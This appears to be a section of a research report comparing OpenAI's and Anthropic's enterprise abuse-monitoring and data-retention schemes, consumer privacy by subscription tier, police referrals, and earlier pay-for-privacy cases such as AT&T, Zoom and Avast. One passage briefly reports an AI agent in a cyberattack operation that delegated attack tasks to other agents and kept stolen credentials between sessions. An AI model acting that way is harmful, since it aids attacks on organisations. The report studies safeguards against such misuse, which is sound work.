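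OpenAI presented PSP as a way to keep its ZDR promise, but that promise has conditions. After giving written notice, OpenAI can make particular models unavailable to a customer under ZDR and move that customer to Private Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead apply Safety Retention, under which it may keep flagged text and have people read it. OpenAI therefore also reserves a right to keep data, but applies it to individual customers, while Anthropic's June rule covered everyone who used certain models. The advance notice protects honest customers, though it would also alert a dishonest one, who could then stop or go elsewhere.

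### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers contributed to the design. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they included eight members of an organisation for the security chiefs of large American banks, and these eight spent months considering who could see what.

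Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and encrypt it with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an organisation with EFS may not have all of them.

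Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. They also have to apply, and completing the form doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible organisations use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR, and it later extended this to Fable 5.2. The temporary arrangement covers the organisations' internal applications, and the makers of some products built on Claude can offer it to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw it, and classifiers still check each request. The concession weakens Anthropic's claim that it needed to keep data for 30 days, at least for customers it had vetted. Either it judged that those customers posed little risk, or it accepted a greater risk for a few months to keep their business.

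EFS reached public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and Pogorelec (2026) described the system two days later in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. When EFS detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer can collect from its storage or feed into its security software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so investigators have to look up the conversations separately.

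The beta covered Anthropic's own platform and Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. In some of these deployments, including Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's systems. A customer that already trusts Amazon with its files doesn't also have to trust Anthropic with them.

Anthropic mostly changed who could store customers' data, although Willing's headline said it had dropped the retention requirement. In December, Anthropic or a cloud provider still kept data from Fable 5.2 for 30 days unless the customer had EFS or the temporary exemption.

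### Who holds and sees what

| Design | Where the text is | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff can see | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day default | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | Eligible customers can use their own | Flagged conversations, with every access logged | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's EFS | In the customer's cloud storage, if it chooses this | The customer, if it chooses this | No prompts or responses under fully automated review | The customer |
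| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | In the customer's cloud storage | The customer can add a key that OpenAI's software needs as well as its own | The category and severity of an alert | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | On OpenAI's servers | The customer, according to the August preview | No text, unless the law requires it | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert |

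EFS and PSP may differ most in how much text they record. EFS analyses a window of the customer's traffic. PSP records only the requests that a classifier flags and a sample of the rest, so it stores a much smaller amount of sensitive text but gives the software less to compare.

In the earlier example, suppose none of the 20 requests was suspicious enough for the classifier to refer, and the sample included one request in ten. The record would then contain about two of the 20, and the software would estimate the chance that the user is malicious at only about 1 in 25,000. OpenAI can reduce this problem by sampling more or by having the classifier refer mildly suspicious requests, but each change brings PSP closer to storing everything.

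### What the new designs give up

Having the customer investigate works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, or one of the bank's AI agents is breaking into databases it isn't supposed to access, the bank wants to stop the misuse and knows its own systems better than Anthropic does. These cases are realistic. Pogorelec cites an operation, which Anthropic described in September, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent in the operation delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

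Alerting the customer works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert goes to the people causing the harm. OpenAI's design gives some protection, since its staff learn the alert's category and severity and can suspend the account. Anthropic emphasises that alerts go directly to the customer, and doesn't explain in its announcement what its own staff would learn about a customer who ignored them. Anthropic's vetting of applicants should exclude most criminal businesses, but not a dishonest member of a legitimate company's security team.

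A small customer may also be unable to investigate well. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on PSP in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argues that ZDR moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer without reducing it. A large bank has staff who can read an alert overnight, but a software firm with ten employees may not open one until Monday, and an automated attack could have finished by then. That firm might be safer with 30 days of logs at Anthropic and a trained reviewer, though it would have less privacy.

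Splitting the records between customers could also hide an attacker who uses several of them. If someone has stolen credentials from three companies, each company sees a third of the activity and has no reason to contact the others. The provider's software might still link the activity, since both providers say they want to detect patterns across accounts. But they haven't explained in their announcements how much their software can compare between one customer's storage and another's.

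The providers also learn less from their mistakes. Anthropic doesn't use text from EFS to train models or classifiers, so if a classifier repeatedly flags a hospital's harmless questions about viruses, Anthropic may not find out why unless the hospital shares some examples. Anthropic can learn more freely from consumers' flagged conversations.

All of this depends on software that can read text the provider's staff can't. Customers still have to trust the provider when their text is encrypted, because the monitoring software has to decrypt it before analysing it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this point and notes that, in late August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Customers had to rely on the companies' own account of what the software sent back.

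Engineers can reduce the need for that trust. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a machine that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that such tools can give stronger guarantees than a policy does. The talk also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because customers who have checked one version of the monitoring software have to check the next one too.

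Courts can still order a customer to hand over text it stores. It is less clear whether someone suing OpenAI or Anthropic could obtain records that the customer holds but the company's software can read.

For a large organisation with a good security team, EFS or PSP still looks better than either of the older choices. The organisation keeps control of its text, and the provider gets a chance to notice attacks that checking requests one at a time would miss. The size of that benefit is hard to judge. The best evidence would be the number of attacks each company caught only by comparing stored requests, but neither gave that figure when it announced its system.

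### Consumers and referrals to the police

Neither company offers these systems to consumers. ZDR doesn't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, or to Claude's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and PSP and EFS are for organisations. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive that people ever have. Yet individuals can't get the same protection for a medical diagnosis that a company can get to keep its sales forecasts from OpenAI's staff.

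Some of this difference has a practical reason. Most individuals have no security team and no cloud storage for logs, and sending an alert about a possible murder to the person planning it would be useless. A version in which the provider stores encrypted text that only software reads would suit consumers better. But somebody would still have to investigate the most serious alerts, so this version would need an exception for human review, like the one in Christakis's proposed Sealed Mode.

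The most serious result of such an investigation is a referral to the police. Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user doesn't have to name a target, method and time. Automated systems flag the conversations, trained staff review them in context, and experts on mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

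The authorities in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of talking to ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the replies could matter to his defence, since they might show whether he was planning a crime or writing something in response to the chatbot.

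Two hundred referrals in three months is very few for a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, about one for every six million. The figure doesn't show whether OpenAI finds most of the dangerous cases or reports the right people. OpenAI hasn't said how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering the second half of 2026, but hasn't committed to including these numbers.

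OpenAI also hasn't broken the referrals down by tier. They came from ChatGPT, so they can come from both free and paid personal accounts. They can probably come from ChatGPT's business workspaces too, because OpenAI's staff can read some of those conversations when investigating abuse or incidents. Use of the ordinary API could also lead to referrals, but the published total covers only ChatGPT.

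OpenAI would find it much harder to make a referral based on ZDR traffic, because its staff would normally have no conversation to assess. Under PSP, they would see only a category and a severity. If someone typed a threat into a shop's chatbot that ran on ZDR, the shop would probably have to find the conversation and call the police itself.

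## Who ends up with the weaker protection?

Almost everyone who uses ChatGPT is on consumer terms, and most of them pay nothing. People with little money are more likely to use the free tier, which has ads and a smaller model. The weaker data terms also affect people with much higher incomes, because they apply to anyone using a personal account.

### How many people are on each tier

OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). That is about one in twelve of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The total combines personal and business subscriptions, and OpenAI hasn't said how many there are of each.

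In February, ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). It also had 9 million paying business users, according to Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), a blog post that relayed OpenAI's announcement. By this rough estimate, business users made up about 15% of paying users. The table is based on the assumption that this share has not changed.

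| Tier | Estimated users, December 2026 | Share of weekly users | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.1 billion | 92% | Consumer |
| Personal subscription | 85 million | 7% | Consumer |
| Business | 15 million | 1% | Commercial |

The business estimate could be badly wrong, and it's unclear whether OpenAI counts education accounts. But even with 30 million business users, more than 97% of ChatGPT's users would be on consumer terms. The table also excludes people who use OpenAI's models through another company's app.

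Some subscribers get little more protection than free users. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI expected its growth in 2026 to come largely from Go, a subscription that carries ads and runs on the same model as the free tier. OpenAI hasn't said how many of its subscribers are on Go.

Digiday reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers for July 2026, but that figure may be out of date, since Mr Branding gives the same number for all paying subscribers in July 2025.

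### Who pays and who doesn't

American bank records show that few households pay for AI so far, and that richer households are more likely to. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's customer households paid for an AI service, typically $20 a month. Households earning more than $125,000 were the most likely to pay, and younger generations were more likely to than older ones. CBS News reported a similar figure of 2% from another bank, PNC, compared with roughly 25% for streaming.

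These figures probably miss some subscribers, because the banks can't see what an employer pays for, and a subscription bought through a phone's app store may appear under the store's name. The gap between income groups may also be narrowing in relative terms. Bank of America found that spending was growing fastest among households earning $75,000 to $125,000. Consumer Edge, which sells card data, reports in *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* that the share of people paying roughly doubled in a year, with growth in every income and age group. The title suggests that the gap in percentage points still grew.

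Many free users could afford to pay. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students at Middlebury College, an elite private college. Only 11.4% of those who used AI paid for any AI service, while 88% used the free version of ChatGPT. Men and Asian students were more likely than others to have a subscription.

Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 57% of those under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Education and income matter more at work. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, about one in five Americans uses AI professionally, and the share rises sharply with education and income.

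An estimated almost 90% of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada, a figure cited in The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that growth since 2023 has been fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. By November 2026, India had more weekly users than any other country, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

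It's much harder to say who the free users are. OpenAI publishes ages, countries and likely genders in *Signals individual data* (2026), but combines users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It could presumably separate them, because the same page has a chart comparing how often people on each plan use ChatGPT for work. OpenAI's adoption figures also exclude under-18s, few of whom are likely to have their own subscription.

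One of the few datasets on free users alone comes from Microsoft. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) analysed 2024 conversations from the free version of Bing Copilot, after identifying information was removed. This was possible partly because the free product's terms allowed research use. The study excluded people with fewer than five conversations, so its results describe regular users in 2024. The results can't show how free users differ from subscribers today.

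### What a subscription costs an American and an Indian family

The median family income in Pew's survey panel is about $77,800, adjusted to a household of three. The table's rough Indian equivalent is three people's share of India's economic output in 2024, which was about $2,700 per person by World Bank figures. This overstates what a typical family has to spend, because output includes company profits and government spending, and the average is above the median.

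| | American family of three | Indian family of three |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $77,800 | $8,100 |
| A year of Plus at the US price ($240) | 0.3% of income | 3% of income |
| A year of Go at the local price | 0.1% ($96) | 0.7% ($60) |

According to The Decoder, Go cost around $5 a month in India in early 2026. Even at that discount, Go costs the Indian family a larger share of its income than Plus costs the American family, yet only the American family gets an ad-free service with a better model.

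Companies have also given paid plans away in India. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering a free year of Go to people who signed up there. Around the same time, Google and the phone company Jio started giving Jio customers 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan. Recipients got higher usage limits and, in Google's case, better models. But both are personal plans on consumer terms, so the offers didn't change the training default.

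These offers may not last. The first of OpenAI's free one-year subscriptions ended in November 2026. That month, EconoTimes reported that the head of OpenAI's Indian business had described how hard it was to turn users into paying subscribers. Someone who can't afford to renew goes back to the free tier, and their old conversations stay in the account unless they delete them.

### Work on personal accounts

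People also enter their employers' and clients' information into consumer tiers. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. Independent survey questions often cover AI use at work but not who provides the account, so the resulting figures are only an upper limit on how many people use a personal account for work.

The best of these surveys on sensitive information, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), screened 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 601 who used one at work, 22% shared sensitive information and 19% never removed it from what they typed. Over 92% said they never entered passwords, bank details or passport numbers. People may underreport sharing sensitive information, or not realise that something like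 a customer's complaint is sensitive. The survey also didn't separate personal accounts from employers' accounts, so some of this sharing may have been covered by business terms.

OpenAI's data show that people do a lot of work on personal plans. Elfsight, a software vendor, puts the non-work share of consumer ChatGPT use at 73%, which leaves about 27% for work. Some of that work comes from the self-employed, who have no employer's account to use. Much of the rest must be harmless, such as asking for a spreadsheet formula.

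Giving people an approved chatbot doesn't stop them using their own. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed staff and students at a university that provided its own chatbot. Of the 116 people who regularly used both that chatbot and ChatGPT, 87.1% were on ChatGPT's free version and 10.3% on a paid plan. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) found a similar overlap in a sample of only 63 people. Of these, 36 paid for AI themselves, 33 had an employer that provided or paid for it, and 17 used only free versions, so at least 23 had both their own paid AI and their employer's.

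Employees have understandable reasons to keep using a personal account. It may have a better model than the employer's tool, or hold months of useful history. They may also prefer sharing their chats with a company they don't know to using a tool where their manager can read them.

Grosse and Ebert describe an employee who pastes a whole customer-support ticket into a chatbot, including the client's name, email address and account details. If the employee uses a personal ChatGPT account, neither the client nor the employer has agreed to the OpenAI consumer terms that apply. Unless the employee has turned training off, OpenAI may train on the client's complaint and have a contractor read it.

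The employer may have an Enterprise contract or even zero data retention, but neither covers text in an employee's personal account. The employer may also have broken European law, because it is responsible for the client's data and has no contract with OpenAI for that account. It can tell the employee to delete the chat but can't check that they did. The client is in the weakest position, since they probably don't know the conversation exists and so have no reason to ask anyone to delete it.

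Small firms' clients may end up with weaker protection more often. Brookings found that AI use was nearly identical in small and large businesses, but a firm with five employees is less likely to have a legal department that insists on a business tier.

### What users know about the settings

A free user who turns off training keeps more of their conversations out of future models than a $500-a-month subscriber who leaves it on. The default still matters, because the evidence suggests that most people don't know about the setting.

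In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 53.8% of regular users didn't know that companies could use their conversations to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies didn't do this. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, while 76.5% were unsure. About 70% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the lack of awareness isn't limited to people with little education. The survey is from 2024, and awareness has probably risen since then because of Anthropic's pop-up and the reporting on Project Lily.

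More recent research suggests that people still have trouble. *What Users Ask, Policies Miss* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,994 privacy concerns from 1,531 Reddit discussions about five AI providers with the providers' policies. It found 3,137 gaps. In about 41% of these, users lacked awareness, while others came from missing or vague policies. The percentage wouldn't apply to users in general, because people who discuss AI on Reddit probably know more about it than the average user, but also tend to post when something confuses them.

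Some users know about the opt-out but worry that using it will limit their access to features. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) found people wondering whether opting out had stopped them from getting voice chat or logging in to ChatGPT's iPhone app. Others found the controls hard to navigate or complained that policies kept changing. A user who suspects that opting out removes features may leave training on, even if the suspicion is wrong.

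Offering an opt-out may not reassure people either. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) tested how different controls affected people's willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. Participants were much less willing when they could opt out of training than when they could delete their conversations, and the most common concern was confusion about how training works. Of those shown the opt-out, only 14% said they had used one in earlier emotional conversations. Deletion is easier to understand, but without an opt-out, a conversation may be used for training before the user deletes it.

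People do care about privacy. About seven in ten Americans in the Pew survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and people who avoided chatbots often gave privacy as a major reason. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that users were unwilling to give chatbots access to their emails, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. The offer was hypothetical, and many people have since connected their email to an assistant. But people can worry about privacy in general without knowing which setting to turn off.

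Grosse and Ebert didn't compare subscribers with free users. If subscribers change the setting more often, they have better protection in practice despite the same terms. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many people on each plan have opted out.

### Free for teachers, $6,000 a year on consumer terms

ChatGPT for Teachers gives its users business-grade data protection at no charge. OpenAI launched it in November 2025 and made it free to verified American schoolteachers until June 2027. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists it with Business, Enterprise and Edu among the products whose data the company doesn't train on by default.

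Individual teachers have little bargaining power, but American schools have legal duties over student records, and a district can ban a product it considers unsafe. The pattern is similar for patients' data in ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to be generous, since teachers who like the product may persuade their districts to buy it. The free period has an end date, so the protection may eventually depend on whether a district pays.

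The opposite case is the $500-a-month personal plan that OpenAI announced in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). It costs $6,000 a year and allows training on user data by default, while two Business seats cost $480 a year and have that training turned off. A wealthy retiree who uses the personal plan to discuss a will or an illness therefore has weaker data terms than a junior office worker whose employer bought the cheapest workspace.

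### Money or membership?

For advertising and the choice of model, protection depends mostly on whether the user pays, and people in poorer countries are least able to afford it. But anyone who can afford it can buy it without belonging to an organisation.

Paying more for a personal account doesn't change its protections against training and routine human review. Those depend on whether the person uses an organisation's account or works in one of the few professions with a special version. Most of these organisations don't negotiate their terms. A small firm that buys five Business seats online accepts OpenAI's standard terms, but it benefits from protections that other customers' legal duties made necessary.

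Americans with more education and income are more likely to use AI professionally, so they are presumably also more likely to have an employer that provides a business account. But they have that protection only at work. A bank's lawyer who asks ChatGPT about their own divorce at home is usually back on consumer terms, and few employers would want that conversation in the company's workspace.

The least protected people are those who can't afford a paid plan and don't belong to an organisation that provides an enterprise one, such as a self-employed tailor in India who uses the free tier to answer customers. Even if the tailor saved up for Plus, the customers' messages could still be used for training unless the tailor also found the setting to opt out.

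## What happened when other software charged for privacy or security?

Companies charged for privacy and security long before ChatGPT, and several later changed course. AT&T and Zoom dropped their plans after criticism, and Microsoft stopped charging for some security records after hackers linked to China read American officials' email. Twitter went ahead with its charge. Avast sold the browsing histories of people who had installed its software for protection.

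| Company | Protection | Price or condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Fast broadband without tracking for ads | $29 a month or more | It ended the tracking in 2016 and gave everyone the lower price |
| Zoom | End-to-end encryption for video calls | A paid account | It included free users who verified a phone number |
| Twitter | Login codes by text message | $8 a month | It took the codes away from non-subscribers in March 2023 |
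| Microsoft | Detailed records of access to email | Its top licence | It gave the records to more customers after the 2023 intrusion |
| Avast | Antivirus software and browser extensions | Often no charge, but Avast sold browsing data | It paid $16.5 million to settle with a US regulator |

### AT&T's fee for broadband without tracking

In 2013, AT&T began charging customers of GigaPower, its fibre broadband service, extra for privacy. In Austin, customers paid $70 a month if they joined Internet Preferences, a programme that let AT&T track their browsing to sell targeted advertising, and $99 if they didn't, according to Next TV's *AT&T to Drop ‘Internet Preferences’ Program for GigaPower*. For those who also wanted TV or phone service, opting out could cost more than $60 a month, according to Fox Business' *AT&T Drops Its Controversial Extra Charge for Privacy*. Legal scholars call this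 arrangement "pay for privacy", and *Paying for Privacy and the Personal Data Economy* (Elvy, 2017) examines it at length.

Customers couldn't stop AT&T's tracking by changing browser settings or deleting cookies, because AT&T carried all of their internet traffic and could inspect it on the way. Even when customers paid for privacy, AT&T could still collect their browsing information for "other purposes", according to the legal news site JD Supra.

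In *AT&T Charging Customers to Not Spy on Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that AT&T could reasonably charge customers for the revenue it gave up by not tracking them, but he worried that privacy would become a luxury.

The lost-revenue argument depends on how much revenue is lost. The $29 monthly fee came to $348 a year, probably more than AT&T earned from tracking one household. In September 2016, AT&T announced that it would end the programme (Pressman, 2016, *Here’s Why AT&T Internet Customers Won’t Pay Extra for Privacy Anymore*). It gave all GigaPower customers the lowest price for their speed and area. It also confirmed that it would stop collecting the data, according to the Benton Institute's *AT&T to end targeted ads program, give all users lowest available price*. AT&T could evidently sell broadband for $70 without tracking anyone, although competition from Google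 may have left it little choice.

AT&T said it wanted to simplify its offering. It may also have wanted to avoid a fight with the Federal Communications Commission, which was then considering privacy rules for broadband companies, as Light Reading's *Consumer Privacy Still an Elusive Goal* (2016) pointed out. The commission adopted rules that October, but Congress repealed them in 2017, leaving AT&T's customers to rely on the company's own decision.

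### Zoom's plan to exclude free users from encryption

Zoom became an everyday tool in spring 2020, when the pandemic moved meetings and lessons online. It encrypted calls, but its servers created the keys, so Zoom was technically able to decrypt the calls. With end-to-end encryption, the host's device creates the keys and shares them only with the other participants, so Zoom's servers pass on the call but can't decrypt it.

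In early June 2020, Zoom said it would offer end-to-end encryption only to paying customers. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, said the company wanted to work with the FBI and local police "in case some people use Zoom for a bad purpose". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *Zoom’s Additional Encryption Measures Will Only Protect Paying Users* (2020) that Zoom would still be able to access free users' calls.

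Zoom had a more serious argument than Yuan's remark suggested. XDA Developers' *Zoom end-to-end encryption won’t be available to free users* (2020) reports that Zoom's security consultant, Alex Stamos, said most abuse came from people who had signed up with false identities. Zoom's safety staff could enter a suspicious meeting and report what they saw, but not if it was end-to-end encrypted.

In comments quoted in TechHQ's *Zoom is offering full end-to-end encryption for all users*, Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future replied that Zoom would be leaving the people most likely to face surveillance or harassment without protection. Greer also warned of a precedent in which only those who could afford safety would get it. Dissidents and abused spouses, for example, may not be business customers.

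Zoom changed its plan on 17 June, saying free users would get end-to-end encryption if they verified a phone number. *End-to-End Encryption Update* (Yuan, 2020) said the company had consulted civil liberties groups, child-safety advocates, governments and its own users. *Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure* (Grant, 2020) attributed the reversal to pressure from the public and members of Congress.

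Asking for a phone number was a better answer to Stamos's concern than a paywall, because it could make abuse harder without charging everyone else. Most people already have a number, and someone banned for abuse needs a new one to return. But a person hiding from a government may not want to give Zoom a number registered in their name, and safety staff still can't see inside an encrypted meeting.

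Zoom launched end-to-end encryption for free and paid users on 26 October 2020 (Zoom, 2020). Users had to switch it on, which initially disabled some other features, including cloud recording. Many meetings on both free and paid accounts therefore continued without it.

### Twitter's charge for text-message codes

Two-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message, a code from an authenticator app, or a small physical key. In February 2023, Twitter announced that only subscribers to Twitter Blue, which cost $8 a month on the web, could keep using text-message codes. Everyone else had until 20 March to switch to another method, after which Twitter would turn off their text codes.

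Twitter said criminals were abusing codes sent by text message. Text messages are the weakest of the three methods, because a criminal can persuade a phone company to move someone's number to a new SIM card and then receive their codes. Sending texts also costs money, and Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, said fake requests for codes were costing it $60 million a year.

It was odd for Twitter to reserve text-message login codes for people who paid if they were too insecure for ordinary users. Ducklin (2023), in *Twitter tells users*, made fun of this, and Greer, who had also criticised Zoom, advised subscribers to switch to an app too. Apps and physical keys still worked without a subscription, so a free user who switched to an app was safer than a subscriber who kept using text messages.

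In NPR's *Twitter will limit uses of SMS 2-factor authentication* (2023), Greer predicted that millions of users might lose their second factor and never replace it. Twitter's own figures made this a reasonable worry. In the second half of 2021, only 2.6% of active accounts used any second factor, and about 74% of those used text messages, the method Twitter was limiting.

Unlike AT&T and Zoom, Twitter didn't back down. It could have saved the same money more safely by making people choose a new method, or explicitly refuse one, before it turned off the old one. Losing an account can also harm people other than its owner, because a thief can use it to send scams to the owner's followers.

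### Microsoft's premium security logs

The intrusion into Microsoft's email service began with a weakness in how the company managed keys for consumer accounts. Microsoft ran one identity system for personal accounts and another for organisations. Both used secret signing keys to create tokens, digital passes that let a signed-in person open their email. The US government later asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft replaced organisations' keys automatically but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after an outage linked to the manual process, so a consumer key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

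A hacking group linked to China obtained that key, and Microsoft still didn't know how when the board finished its review. The key should have opened only personal email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it on organisations' mailboxes too. Microsoft's neglect of its consumer system had therefore put its largest customers at risk. In May and June 2023, the hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

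The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had bought a top government licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages in a mailbox. Its security staff had written a rule to search this log for unusual activity. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft then spent ten days confirming the intrusion and looking for other victims. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it was one of them.

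The US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI knew of no other log that would have caught the hackers, according to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). They strongly encouraged organisations to turn on the premium logs, which then required Microsoft's top licence. The commercial version listed at $57 per user per month, $21 more than the licence below it, although it included much more than logs.

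This embarrassed Microsoft, whose own error had made the intrusion possible. On 19 July, about a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft said it would give customers on standard plans the detailed email logs and more than 30 other kinds of log at no extra charge. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Federal agencies began receiving the expanded logs in early 2024.

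The board recommended that all cloud companies provide the logs needed to detect and investigate intrusions "without additional charge". Even after Microsoft's change, Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, told organisations to ask for complete access to logs without having to buy premium products.

Free logs help only organisations that read them. The State Department had staff who knew what normal access looked like and investigated an alert that could have been a false alarm. A dentist's office with the same log probably wouldn't have noticed the hackers. But one capable customer's alert helped protect 21 other organisations, so there is good reason to give the logs to as many customers as possible.

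### Avast's trade in browsing data

Avast sold security software and gave away a popular free version. From 2015, Avast invited people on its download page to "shield your privacy", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that Avast's software and browser extensions collected people's browsing information, which its subsidiary Jumpshot then sold.

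Jumpshot advertised data from more than 100 million people. One contract promised the advertising group Omnicom an "All Clicks Feed" covering half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries, and allowed Omnicom to combine it with data brokers' records on individuals. Combining the data could reveal who people were even after their names had been removed. For example, if a browsing history shows that someone read about a rare illness and visited the staff page of a small school, another company's records may be enough to identify them.

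Many customers had no way to learn that Jumpshot was selling their browsing data. Before October 2018, Avast's privacy policy didn't mention the sales, according to InfoLawGroup's *FTC Finalizes $16.5M Settlement with Avast Over Sales of Browsing Data*. The policy said the products collected browsing information only to find the source of an infection. Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after journalists exposed the sales.

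In a 2024 settlement with the FTC, Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. The FTC also banned it from selling browsing data for advertising and ordered it to delete data. The payment comes to at most about 17 cents per person in the data that Jumpshot advertised. The ban is probably more useful than the payment, because it limits how Avast can make money in future.

AT&T told customers what privacy would cost, but Avast's customers thought they were getting protection from tracking and had no chance to compare prices. The Avast case also shows why selling security products is weak evidence of how a company treats data. Antivirus software needs to know which sites a person visits in order to look for dangerous ones, and the same access makes it well suited to spying on that person.

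### Did paying for an app buy privacy?

The best test of whether paying protects people comes from mobile apps, because many developers offered free and paid versions of the same app. *The Price is (Not) Right* (Han, Reyes and colleagues, 2020) compared 5,877 such pairs from Google's app store.

Google didn't link free apps to their paid versions, so the researchers matched them. They took popular free apps with "free" or "lite" in their names and showed each one to three online workers, along with every paid app from the same developer. The workers picked the paid version if they could find one, and the researchers checked the matches, which produced 7,023 possible pairs. The researchers dropped 182 whose paid version cost more than $10, 680 that were no longer available and 284 that they couldn't buy or run. They bought the rest in April 2019 for an average of $2.35.

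The researchers examined each app's code to see which outside companies' software it contained and which sensitive parts of a phone it could use, such as the location or contacts. They then ran the free and paid versions at the same time on identical phones, with software making the same random taps on each, and recorded what personal data the apps sent and where. They compared the two versions on a behavior only if the free one showed it.

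| What the free version did | Pairs | Paid version did all the same | Other paid versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for access to sensitive data or functions | 2,887 | 74% | 26% asked for some or none of it |
| Contained outside companies' code | 5,680 | 45% | 49% kept some of it, 6% none |
| Sent personal data to other companies or servers | 1,599 | 32% | 16% sent some of it, 52% none |

The last row matters most, because an app can contain code that it never uses or have permission to read contacts without reading them. Slightly more than half of the paid versions stopped all the observed sharing, but nothing in the app store showed buyers which ones did. Of the 2,499 pairs whose privacy policies could be compared, only 3.7% had relevant differences.

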